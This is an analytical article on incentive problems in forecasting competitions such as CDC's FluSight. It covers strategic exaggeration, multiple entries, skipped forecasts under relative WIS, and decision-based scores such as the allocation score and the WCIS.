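*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) modelled forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. It found that they should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. This can happen even when their beliefs differ. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival reports 90%. If she reports honestly, she wins only when the event doesn't happen,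 so she puts her chance of winning at 20%. Reporting 91% would raise it to 80%.

With more rivals, the best forecaster can have no chance of winning if they report honestly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice correctly reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

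FluSight's main target is a number, and the best strategy for such a target may be to report a different number from the other teams. Suppose three forecasters think admissions are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to the closest single forecast. If all three report the median, 50, each wins a third of the time. If one reports 49 instead, she wins whenever the outcome is below 49.5, or almost half the time.

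Forecasters sometimes act on this incentive. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled each game and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggeration doesn't always harm a combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which averaging strategic forecasts is more accurate than averaging honest ones, because simple averages tend to be too cautious. But they add that better ways of combining forecasts can use honest reports, and an exaggerated forecast would still mislead anyone who relies on a single team.

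### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner from the forecasts and outcomes can always make honesty strictly best. A forecaster has infinitely many possible beliefs, but a fixed rule can divide her possible reports into only a limited number of groups, where all the reports in a group win in the same circumstances. Some different reports must therefore have exactly the same chance of winning, so a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting another.

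They get around this by using a lottery. Their method builds on *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, in which Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) pay each forecaster according to the difference between her score and the average score of the others. For a single event with n forecasters, the organiser:

1. gives each forecaster a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared difference between her probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not)
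2. starts each forecaster with a 1/n chance of winning
3. adds 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others
4. draws the winner using these chances.

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she has the best chance of winning when her own expected score is highest. Under a proper scoring rule, that happens when she reports her true belief. In the example with two forecasters who each believe the chance is 60%, reporting 61% now gives her a 50.4% chance of winning if admissions rise and 49.4% if they don't. Her overall chance is 49.995%, slightly lower than the 50% she would have by reporting her belief.

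In such a draw, the best forecaster often loses. When there are several events, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances across them before making the draw, but then nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters. If CDC had used this method for the 28 models in its 2023–24 evaluation, even a perfect model competing against terrible ones would have had only about a 7% chance of winning.

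A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always wins, but the number required can be very large. By Frongillo and colleagues' formula, about 104,000 yes-or-no events would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the winner of a 28-model contest is within 0.1 of the best model on their accuracy scale. Choosing the highest score would need about 1,300, provided everyone reported honestly. They also propose a lottery based on total scores that needs far fewer events but allows small departures from honesty, up to a limit the organiser can set.

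None of these lotteries suits FluSight well. In the version with separate draws, honest reporting is the best strategy only if forecasters can learn nothing about one event from another, but a rise in flu in Ohio is evidence about flu in Indiana. The method also needs a score with fixed limits, so CDC would have to cap the number of admissions teams could forecast. Teams and health officials might find it hard to accept a ranking decided partly by chance.

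### Does the problem disappear with more questions?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that adding questions to a contest doesn't always make forecasters honest, contrary to a common assumption, even though luck then matters less. In their example, one forecaster knows the exact chance of every event, while her rivals know nothing and report 50% each time. She can improve her chance of winning by moving her reports halfway towards theirs.

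If she is 90% sure of each answer and reports 90%, she beats her rivals on squared error as long as fewer than 30% of her answers are wrong. If she reports 70% instead, she beats them as long as fewer than 40% are wrong. Her average score is worse, but she is so far ahead that she would rather protect her lead. With 12 questions, reporting 70% raises her chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. With 100 questions, she is practically certain to win either way, so the incentive remains but hardly matters.

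Two closely matched forecasters distort their reports less. Monroe and colleagues prove that both will report nearly what they believe if each thinks she has a realistic chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's reports. Tiny exaggerations then help less, because neither knows exactly which number she has to beat. The largest possible distortion shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of independent questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

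FluSight has dozens of models, and to win, each has to beat the best of the others, not one typical rival. Monroe and colleagues expect this to give even skilled forecasters a reason to exaggerate, though they haven't proved it. Their results also assume yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, so they don't directly apply to contests scored with the WIS.

### One season is a small sample

FluSight's 2022–23 evaluation included 6,240 forecasts per model, but these concerned only 1,716 different outcomes. Over 30 weeks, each model made forecasts for 52 states and territories at one, two, three and four weeks ahead, so most weeks were forecast four times in each place.

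These outcomes are also far from independent, because flu tends to rise in many states at once. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if every event is a copy of the first, adding more events says nothing new about who forecasts best. A standard formula shows how quickly even moderate correlation reduces the amount of information. If the difference between two models' scores has a correlation of ρ between any two states, then m states are worth

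m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 52 states are worth about three. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes the software that CDC uses to calculate its scores, warns about such correlation and suggests averaging all the forecasts made on one date before comparing models.

The correlation between states' epidemics also makes it easier for a team to gamble. Suppose 20 equally good teams take part, so each has a 5% chance of coming first. One estimates a 15% chance of an exceptionally large national wave and forecasts that wave in every state. If no other team does the same, it will probably win whenever the wave arrives, which triples its chance of coming first. It will probably finish near the bottom the other 85% of the time. If the states' epidemics were unrelated, the team would have to be lucky in many places at once.

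### Rankings and several models per team

CDC has not offered prize money since the first challenge, but it publishes tables ranking models by relative WIS. A high rank may help a team attract attention or funding. Because forecasts and outcomes are public, a team can work out its position during the season. By March, a team near the bottom might have little to lose from a bold forecast, and a clear leader might prefer to keep its forecasts close to those of its rivals. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers limit what contestants can see of the standings, but health officials need FluSight's forecasts during the season.

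The tables also weaken the incentive to gamble, because they show each model's score and coverage as well as its rank. A team that finishes a close second looks almost as good as the winner, and a team whose gamble fails has a bad score listed beside its name. For a team that mainly wants a respectable score, honest forecasting is still close to the best strategy.

Teams can enter more than one model, which makes gambling safer. If Bob and Charlie in the earlier example were two entries from the same team, that team would always beat Alice. A team can do this without inventing any numbers. The honest forecast of a team that is unsure which of two models is right would combine them, but the team can enter them separately, so that each entry is more confident than the team is.

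Extra entries also give a team more chances to win by luck. A team with one of 20 equally good models has a 5% chance of coming first. If it enters five such models with unrelated errors, against 19 from other teams, its chance rises to 5 in 24, or 21%. Models from the same team usually make similar mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller.

In 2023–24, 28 teams submitted 36 models. In the earlier evaluation by Mathis and colleagues, the team LUcompUncertLab had the most entries, with five models in the 2021–22 table. All five did worse than the baseline, and the best was 13th of 23, so there is no sign that multiple entries brought that team a high rank. Teams have good reasons to enter several models, such as comparing methods, and CDC benefits from seeing the results.

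In those first two admissions seasons, teams could also label a model "other", which kept it out of both the ensemble and the evaluation. This is a sensible way to test an experimental model, and it would distort the table only if teams could change the label after seeing how the model had performed.

### How relative WIS handles missing forecasts

When forecasters can choose their questions, a plain average score rewards them for avoiding the hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this holds even for a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. Suppose her average squared error is 0.09. If an event has a true chance of 50%, an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25, so answering would make her average worse. To protect her average, she should skip the most uncertain questions, those where the true chance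 is between 10% and 90%.

Under the log score, CDC prevented this by scoring each missing forecast as −10. With the WIS, it compares models on the forecasts they have in common. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, give the exact method. For each pair of models, the evaluator takes the forecasts that both submitted and divides one model's average WIS by the other's. If model m has ratios r₁ to r_M against all M models, including itself, then

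θₘ = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_M)^(1/M), and relative WIS = θₘ / θ_baseline.

If no forecasts are missing, this is simply the model's average WIS divided by the baseline's.

The next table shows two teams over a season of 23 quiet weeks and seven busy ones. Team A is always 20% better than the baseline. Team B is also 20% better in quiet weeks but 30% worse in busy ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table compares each team only with the baseline.

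| | Baseline | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average WIS in quiet weeks | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Average WIS in busy weeks | 200 | 160 | 260 |
| Average WIS over all 30 weeks | 62 | 49.6 | 72.9 |
| Average WIS if the team skips the busy weeks | – | 16 | 16 |
| Relative WIS over all 30 weeks | 1 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Relative WIS if the team skips the busy weeks | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If scores were simply averaged, both teams would gain a lot by skipping the busy weeks. Relative WIS removes Team A's gain, because those weeks are hard for the baseline too, but Team B still makes itself look as good as Team A by skipping the weeks in which it expects to do worse than the baseline. Sempere and Lawsen show that the same problem affects other scores that compare a forecaster with the crowd.

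Adjusting for missed forecasts changed how the Influpaint model compared with the baseline in 2022–23. Its average WIS was 61.1, better than the baseline's 67.7, but it had submitted only 76% of the forecasts. Its relative WIS, which adjusts for the missing ones, was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. The forecasts it missed were evidently harder than average.

The full method compares each model with all the others, which creates another way to influence the result. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who makes bad forecasts from fake accounts so that she looks better by comparison. Such entries can't change a team's relative WIS if every FluSight model submits every forecast, but they can if the team or the extra entry has skipped some weeks.

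Suppose Team B's first model skips the busy weeks, and the team enters a second model that scores 60 in quiet weeks and 200 in busy ones. The first model is compared with the second only in the quiet weeks, when the second is very poor, while the baseline is compared with the second over the whole season. With only these three models, the first model's relative WIS falls from 0.80 to 0.63. In a field of 30 models, it would fall only to 0.78 if the other models' scores rose in busy weeks by the same proportion as the baseline's. If CDC compared each model with the baseline alone, the second model would not affect the first model's relative WIS.

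### Thresholds and withheld forecasts

In its published evaluations of the admissions forecasts from 2021–22 to 2023–24, CDC left out models that submitted less than 75% of the forecasts. A team could still skip seven of 30 weeks, as Team B did, and be included. In 2022–23, skipping seven weeks would have been enough to avoid forecasting most of the steep rise in October and November.

The threshold also lets a team avoid being ranked. In 2022–23, a team that knew the rule could have submitted every forecast until mid-March, after 22 of the 30 weeks, then stopped if it was doing badly, and the evaluation would have excluded its model. If enough teams did this, the remaining models would make FluSight forecasts look better than they were.

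Mathis and colleagues excluded three models in 2021–22 and 12 in 2022–23 for submitting too few forecasts, but not all of these models performed poorly. A model based on human judgment, excluded in the second season, was the only one whose 95% intervals contained more than 80% of the outcomes from October to January, when admissions rose and peaked.

CDC has encouraged teams to be selective. Its guidance for the forecast repository used in those two seasons asked teams to use their judgment about what to submit each week, and said they might withhold forecasts they thought were poorly calibrated or "drastically inconsistent with recent trends". The CDC rules for 2025–26 still let teams leave out any target, state or week.

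This advice makes sense if the aim is to give health officials good forecasts. A team that knows its model has malfunctioned shouldn't submit the result. Optional targets also give a team no new reason to misstate the forecasts it does submit, since it has to choose which ones to submit before it knows the outcome. But a forecast that breaks with recent trends may be the first to predict a turning point. If teams withhold such forecasts, the ensemble will be more likely to predict that the current trend will continue, which is already one of its weaknesses.

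CDC could keep targets optional but remove much of the reward for skipping them by filling each gap with the baseline's forecast. Both teams in the table would then have a relative WIS of 0.95 if they skipped the busy weeks. Skipping would worsen Team A's score, so it would submit everything. Team B would still improve its score by skipping, but only because the baseline is better than its own model in those weeks, and it could no longer look as good as Team A.

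### Has anyone measured this in FluSight?

No published study appears to have tested whether FluSight teams exaggerate to win, enter extra models to improve their chances, or skip forecasts to protect their scores. Mathis and colleagues report the share of forecasts submitted for each model, but they don't examine why some were missing.

Their figures allow a rough check of whether teams skipped hard forecasts. If a model's relative WIS is higher than its average WIS divided by the baseline's, the forecasts it didn't submit were probably harder than average. Of the 14 evaluated models with gaps in 2022–23, eight were missing harder forecasts by this measure and six were missing easier ones, though several of the differences were tiny. Teams therefore don't seem to have systematically avoided the weeks and states that were hardest for everyone. But relative WIS gives them little reason to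 do that. A strategic team would skip forecasts that were hard for its own model in particular, and this check can't detect that because nobody can score a forecast that wasn't submitted.

A better test would use the weekly submissions to check whether teams were more likely to miss a week after their model had done badly compared with others, and whether teams that were far behind made bolder forecasts late in the season. Even then, a team that withheld a forecast to protect its rank would look the same as one that followed CDC's advice.

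## Scores that measure how useful a forecast is for decisions

The WIS measures how far a forecast was from the outcome, but not whether following the forecast would have led a hospital planner to a good decision. In 2019, forecasters had defended the multibin score because officials could interpret it, even though it was improper. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed scores based on practical uses of forecasts. The allocation score, which is proper, counts the people who would have gone without care because a planner followed the forecast. The weighted contextual interval score (WCIS), which is improper, compares a forecast's error with the largest error its user could cope with.

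### Dividing a fixed supply

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, imagine a planner who has K units of something scarce, such as hospital beds, and must divide them among several states before knowing how many each will need. The planner chooses the division that leaves the least unmet need on average, according to the forecast. If state i gets xᵢ beds and turns out to need yᵢ, the allocation score is

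AS = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K).

The first term is the total unmet need. The second is the shortage that even a planner with perfect foresight could not have avoided. The best possible score is 0.

Suppose the planner has 200 beds for two states. According to the forecast, state A is equally likely to need any number of beds from 0 to 100, and state B any number from 0 to 300.

| | State A | State B | Total |
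|---|---|---|---|
| Beds sent | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Beds needed | 40 | 220 | 260 |
| Unmet need | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The states needed 260 beds and the planner had 200, so at least 60 people would have gone without a bed however the planner divided the supply. The allocation score is therefore 70 − 60 = 10, which is also the number of beds that stood empty in state A while state B was short.

The planner sends 50 beds to state A and 150 to state B because each state then has the same 50% chance of needing more than it gets. If the planner sent 60 and 140 instead, state A would have a 40% chance of needing more and state B a 53% chance, so moving a bed from A to B would reduce the expected shortage. Gerding and colleagues show that the best division always equalizes these chances, apart from complications when a forecast gives a single value a positive probability.

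The score is proper because the planner picks the division with the lowest expected unmet need according to the forecast. If a forecaster reports what she believes, the planner picks the division she expects to be best, and a false report can't lead to one she expects to be better. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it can't change her incentives. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that the same argument gives a proper score for virtually any decision problem.

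However, the allocation score is not strictly proper. If another team doubled both ranges, to 0–200 for state A and 0–600 for state B, the planner would still send 50 and 150 beds, and the two teams would get the same score whatever happened. The CRPS, which the WIS approximates, would distinguish them, averaging about 25 for the first forecast and 48 for the second. A team that believes the first forecast would get the same allocation score by reporting the second, but the second would badly mislead an official deciding how many beds to buy.

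Gerding and colleagues also propose averaging the score over a range of possible bed supplies, for planners who don't yet know how many beds they will have. Averaging wouldn't distinguish these two forecasts, because they lead to the same division of beds for any supply up to 400.

The WIS can be traced to a different decision. Suppose a planner is buying beds for one state, and each bed costs 1 while each patient without a bed costs 4. The planner should buy up to the 0.75 quantile, where the chance of needing another bed has fallen to one in four. The penalty for that quantile measures how much the planner loses through a poor forecast, and the WIS averages such penalties over planners with different costs. Gerding and colleagues point out that forecasters chose the usual weights because they make the WIS approximate the CRPS, not because they match any particular public health decision.

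### Ranking COVID-19 forecasts by unmet need

Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub during the Omicron wave of 2021–22 to see whether it would change a real ranking. The forecasts were for daily hospital admissions 14 days ahead in the 50 states and Washington DC. A hypothetical planner had 15,000 units to divide among them, and each admission needed one unit. For comparison, they also scored a division in proportion to each state's population, which uses no forecast.

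Nine models submitted forecasts in all 13 weeks from 29 November to 21 February:

| Method | Average WIS | Average allocation score | Model's rank by allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 67 | 526 | 4 |
| Hub's ensemble | 70 | 389 | 1 |
| CU-select | 81 | 502 | 3 |
| Hub's trained ensemble | 87 | 483 | 2 |
| Hub's baseline | 93 | 594 | 5 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 110 | 929 | 8 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 112 | 643 | 6 |
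| MUNI-ARIMA | 116 | 707 | 7 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 155 | 1,473 | 9 |
| Division by population | – | 464 | – |

The same four models led on both scores, but the best by WIS came fourth by allocation score. Only the hub's main ensemble beat allocation in proportion to population, so a planner with this task would have done better with census figures than with any of the other eight models.

The rankings differed more in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the peak, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the outcome in many states, but allocating resources by them would have given too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select ranked fourth by WIS because it forecast too few admissions overall, but first by allocation score because its forecasts were more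 accurate about how the states compared with one another.

The average depends heavily on a few weeks like that one. How supplies are divided makes little difference when they are plentiful, because almost any division meets the need, or when they are very short, because almost any division uses everything. Scores were therefore highest when national admissions were close to 15,000, which happened as admissions rose in late December and fell in late January. Rankings can also depend on the assumed supply. For 3 January, USC-SI_kJalpha ranked third with 15,000 units but seventh when Gerding and colleagues averaged equally over supplies from 200 to 60,000.

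The study also scored forecasts that teams had prepared for another purpose. The hub had collected only 23 quantiles for each state, so the researchers drew a smooth curve through them and assumed tails like those of a bell curve. If a team's own distribution had a longer tail, the planner might not have divided the supply as the team would have advised. Gerding and colleagues show that this makes the calculated score improper, even though the allocation score is proper. A forecast hub could avoid the problem by announcing the supply in advance and asking each team to submit its preferred division.

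### Building in a tolerance for error

The WCIS starts from the user's ability to recover from a bad forecast. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, define a threshold, δ, as the error at which a forecast stops being useful. For a median m and an outcome y, the penalty is

min(|m − y|/δ, 1).

The penalty is 0 for a perfect forecast and rises steadily to 1 at an error of δ, where it stops. For an interval with interval score IS, the penalty is

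min(α × IS/(2δ), 1),

and the WCIS is the plain average of the penalties for the median and all the intervals.

The earlier forecast had a median of 100 admissions and a 50% interval from 80 to 120. Hospitals then admitted 150 patients, so its WIS was 43.3. If the user can cope with an error of 100 admissions, the penalties are 0.5 for the median and 0.4 for the interval, and the WCIS is 0.45, which means the forecast is fairly useful to that user. If the user can cope with an error of only 40, both penalties and the WCIS reach 1, which means the forecast is useless to them.

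Marshall and colleagues tried two ways of setting δ for COVID-19 forecasts. For 42 Maryland hospitals, they used the number of beds each hospital could typically add or remove between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasts 14 days ahead were less certain than those two days ahead but generally scored better, because hospitals had more time to correct a mistake. For the Forecast Hub's ensemble, they based δ on how much each state's bed capacity had changed in the past. Usefulness fell substantially when admissions were surging or declining, and it varied more over time than between states.

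These results depend on δ, and a larger δ makes every forecast look better. Marshall and colleagues accept that the score loses its power without a well-chosen threshold. They also accept that it can treat two forecasts of very different accuracy as equally useless, which they consider appropriate if neither could have helped the user.

### How the cap rewards misreporting

Marshall and colleagues state that the WCIS is improper and demonstrate this empirically in a supplement to their paper. The cap at 1 makes it improper. Without the cap, the WCIS would be a weighted sum of the same penalties as the WIS, divided by δ, and honest quantiles would have the best expected score as long as evaluators fixed δ in advance.

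Suppose a forecaster sees a 45% chance that flu has peaked and a state will have 100 admissions, a 10% chance that it will have 200, and a 45% chance that it will have 300. The user's tolerance is 50 admissions. If the forecaster reports what she believes, her median is 200 and her 50% interval runs from 100 to 300. She could instead report 100 for the median and both ends of the interval.

| Admissions | Her belief | WCIS, honest | WCIS, all at 100 | WIS, honest | WIS, all at 100 |
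|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 1 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 300 | 45% | 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 200 |
| Expected score | | 0.95 | 0.55 | 63.3 | 100 |

A forecaster who thinks flu has probably not peaked can still get her best expected score under the weighted contextual interval score (WCIS) by reporting that it certainly has. Under the weighted interval score (WIS), the same report makes her expected score much worse, because the penalty keeps growing with the size of the error and would be large if admissions reached 300.

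Hedging can also lower the expected penalty when a forecaster's beliefs are more ordinary. Suppose her belief is bell-shaped, centred on 200 admissions with a standard deviation of 40, and the tolerance is 20. Her honest 50% interval runs from 173 to 227. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting about 188 to 212, an interval she believes has only a 24% chance of containing the outcome.

### Tolerance without a reason to misreport

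A score can tolerate errors that don't matter in practice and still be proper if the evaluator applies the tolerance to the decision rather than to the reported numbers. The allocation score, for example, penalizes only errors that would have left someone without a bed unnecessarily. Because the planner has already made the best use of the forecast, the team has nothing to gain by distorting it.

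The WCIS could be repaired in the same way. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, prove that an improper score becomes proper if the evaluator works out the best report for the forecaster's stated belief and then scores that report. In the example, the forecaster would submit her three probabilities, and the evaluator would set the quantiles to 100 before calculating the WCIS. She would get the expected score of 0.55 without lying. But evaluators would need her whole distribution, and FluSight collects only quantiles for admissions.

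CDC could even have kept the multibin score on these terms. In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster did best to report half the probability on week 3 and half on week 5, though she thought week 4 was the most likely peak. CDC could have replaced her forecast with that one for scoring and shown officials her real forecast. But her forecast skill would then no longer have been the probability she gave to weeks near the peak, which would have made it harder to interpret.

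The repair works only if a best report exists. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example close to the multibin score, in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to values within a fixed distance of the outcome. On a continuous scale, she can usually do slightly better by concentrating her forecast more, so the evaluator has no best report to use. FluSight's fixed bins would have avoided this difficulty.

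Repaired scores also tend to share the allocation score's weakness. Different beliefs can lead to the same best report, and a team then has no reason to report what it actually believes. In the flu example, a forecaster who gave a 60% chance to 100 admissions would get the same score as one who gave it 45%. Tolerance can remove the reward for honesty about some details without rewarding dishonesty, but officials may still want those details.

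### Scores for ranking and scores for reporting

A score used to rank teams affects what they submit, but a score can be improper without doing harm if teams don't compete on it and officials only see it afterwards. CDC had used the multibin score both to rank teams and to inform officials.

Marshall and colleagues intend the WCIS for looking back at how useful forecasts were. They warn against using it to rank teams or build ensembles, and recommend the WIS for those purposes. An ensemble whose weights minimize the WCIS could favour overconfident models even if every team had reported honestly.

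The two uses may be hard to keep apart. If CDC published every team's WCIS each summer, a team might start tuning its forecasts to the score, especially if health departments or funders paid attention to it. CDC could reduce this risk by reporting the WCIS only for FluSight's ensemble, as Marshall and colleagues did with the COVID-19 ensemble. Choosing the tolerance δ after the season would also make the score harder to exploit, but it would let evaluators pick a value that made the forecasts look good.

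CDC could also use the allocation score to rank teams if it announced the supply and collected each team's division of it beforehand. The score would work best alongside the WIS, which penalizes a team for getting the total wrong.

Neither score appears to have been applied to influenza. Both papers use COVID-19 data, and recent studies of FluSight still rely on general measures of accuracy. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, for example, uses the WIS, absolute error and coverage.

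A simpler decision-based approach uses a cost-loss problem, in which a planner can pay to prepare for an event or risk a larger loss if it happens. If extra staff cost $20,000 and being short of staff in a surge would cost $100,000, the planner should hire them whenever the chance of a surge is above 20%. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) applies this approach to FluSight forecasts. Blomster's *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Value of Forecast* also uses FluSight data to study how a forecast's value to such a planner relates to its WIS, log score and absolute error.

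FluSight already collects admissions forecasts for every state, which is most of what the allocation score needs. But teams can skip states, and a planner can't divide a national supply using a forecast with gaps. The score also assumes that the supplies don't change how many people fall ill, so it could help compare forecasts for allocating ventilators during a severe flu season, but not for distributing vaccines.
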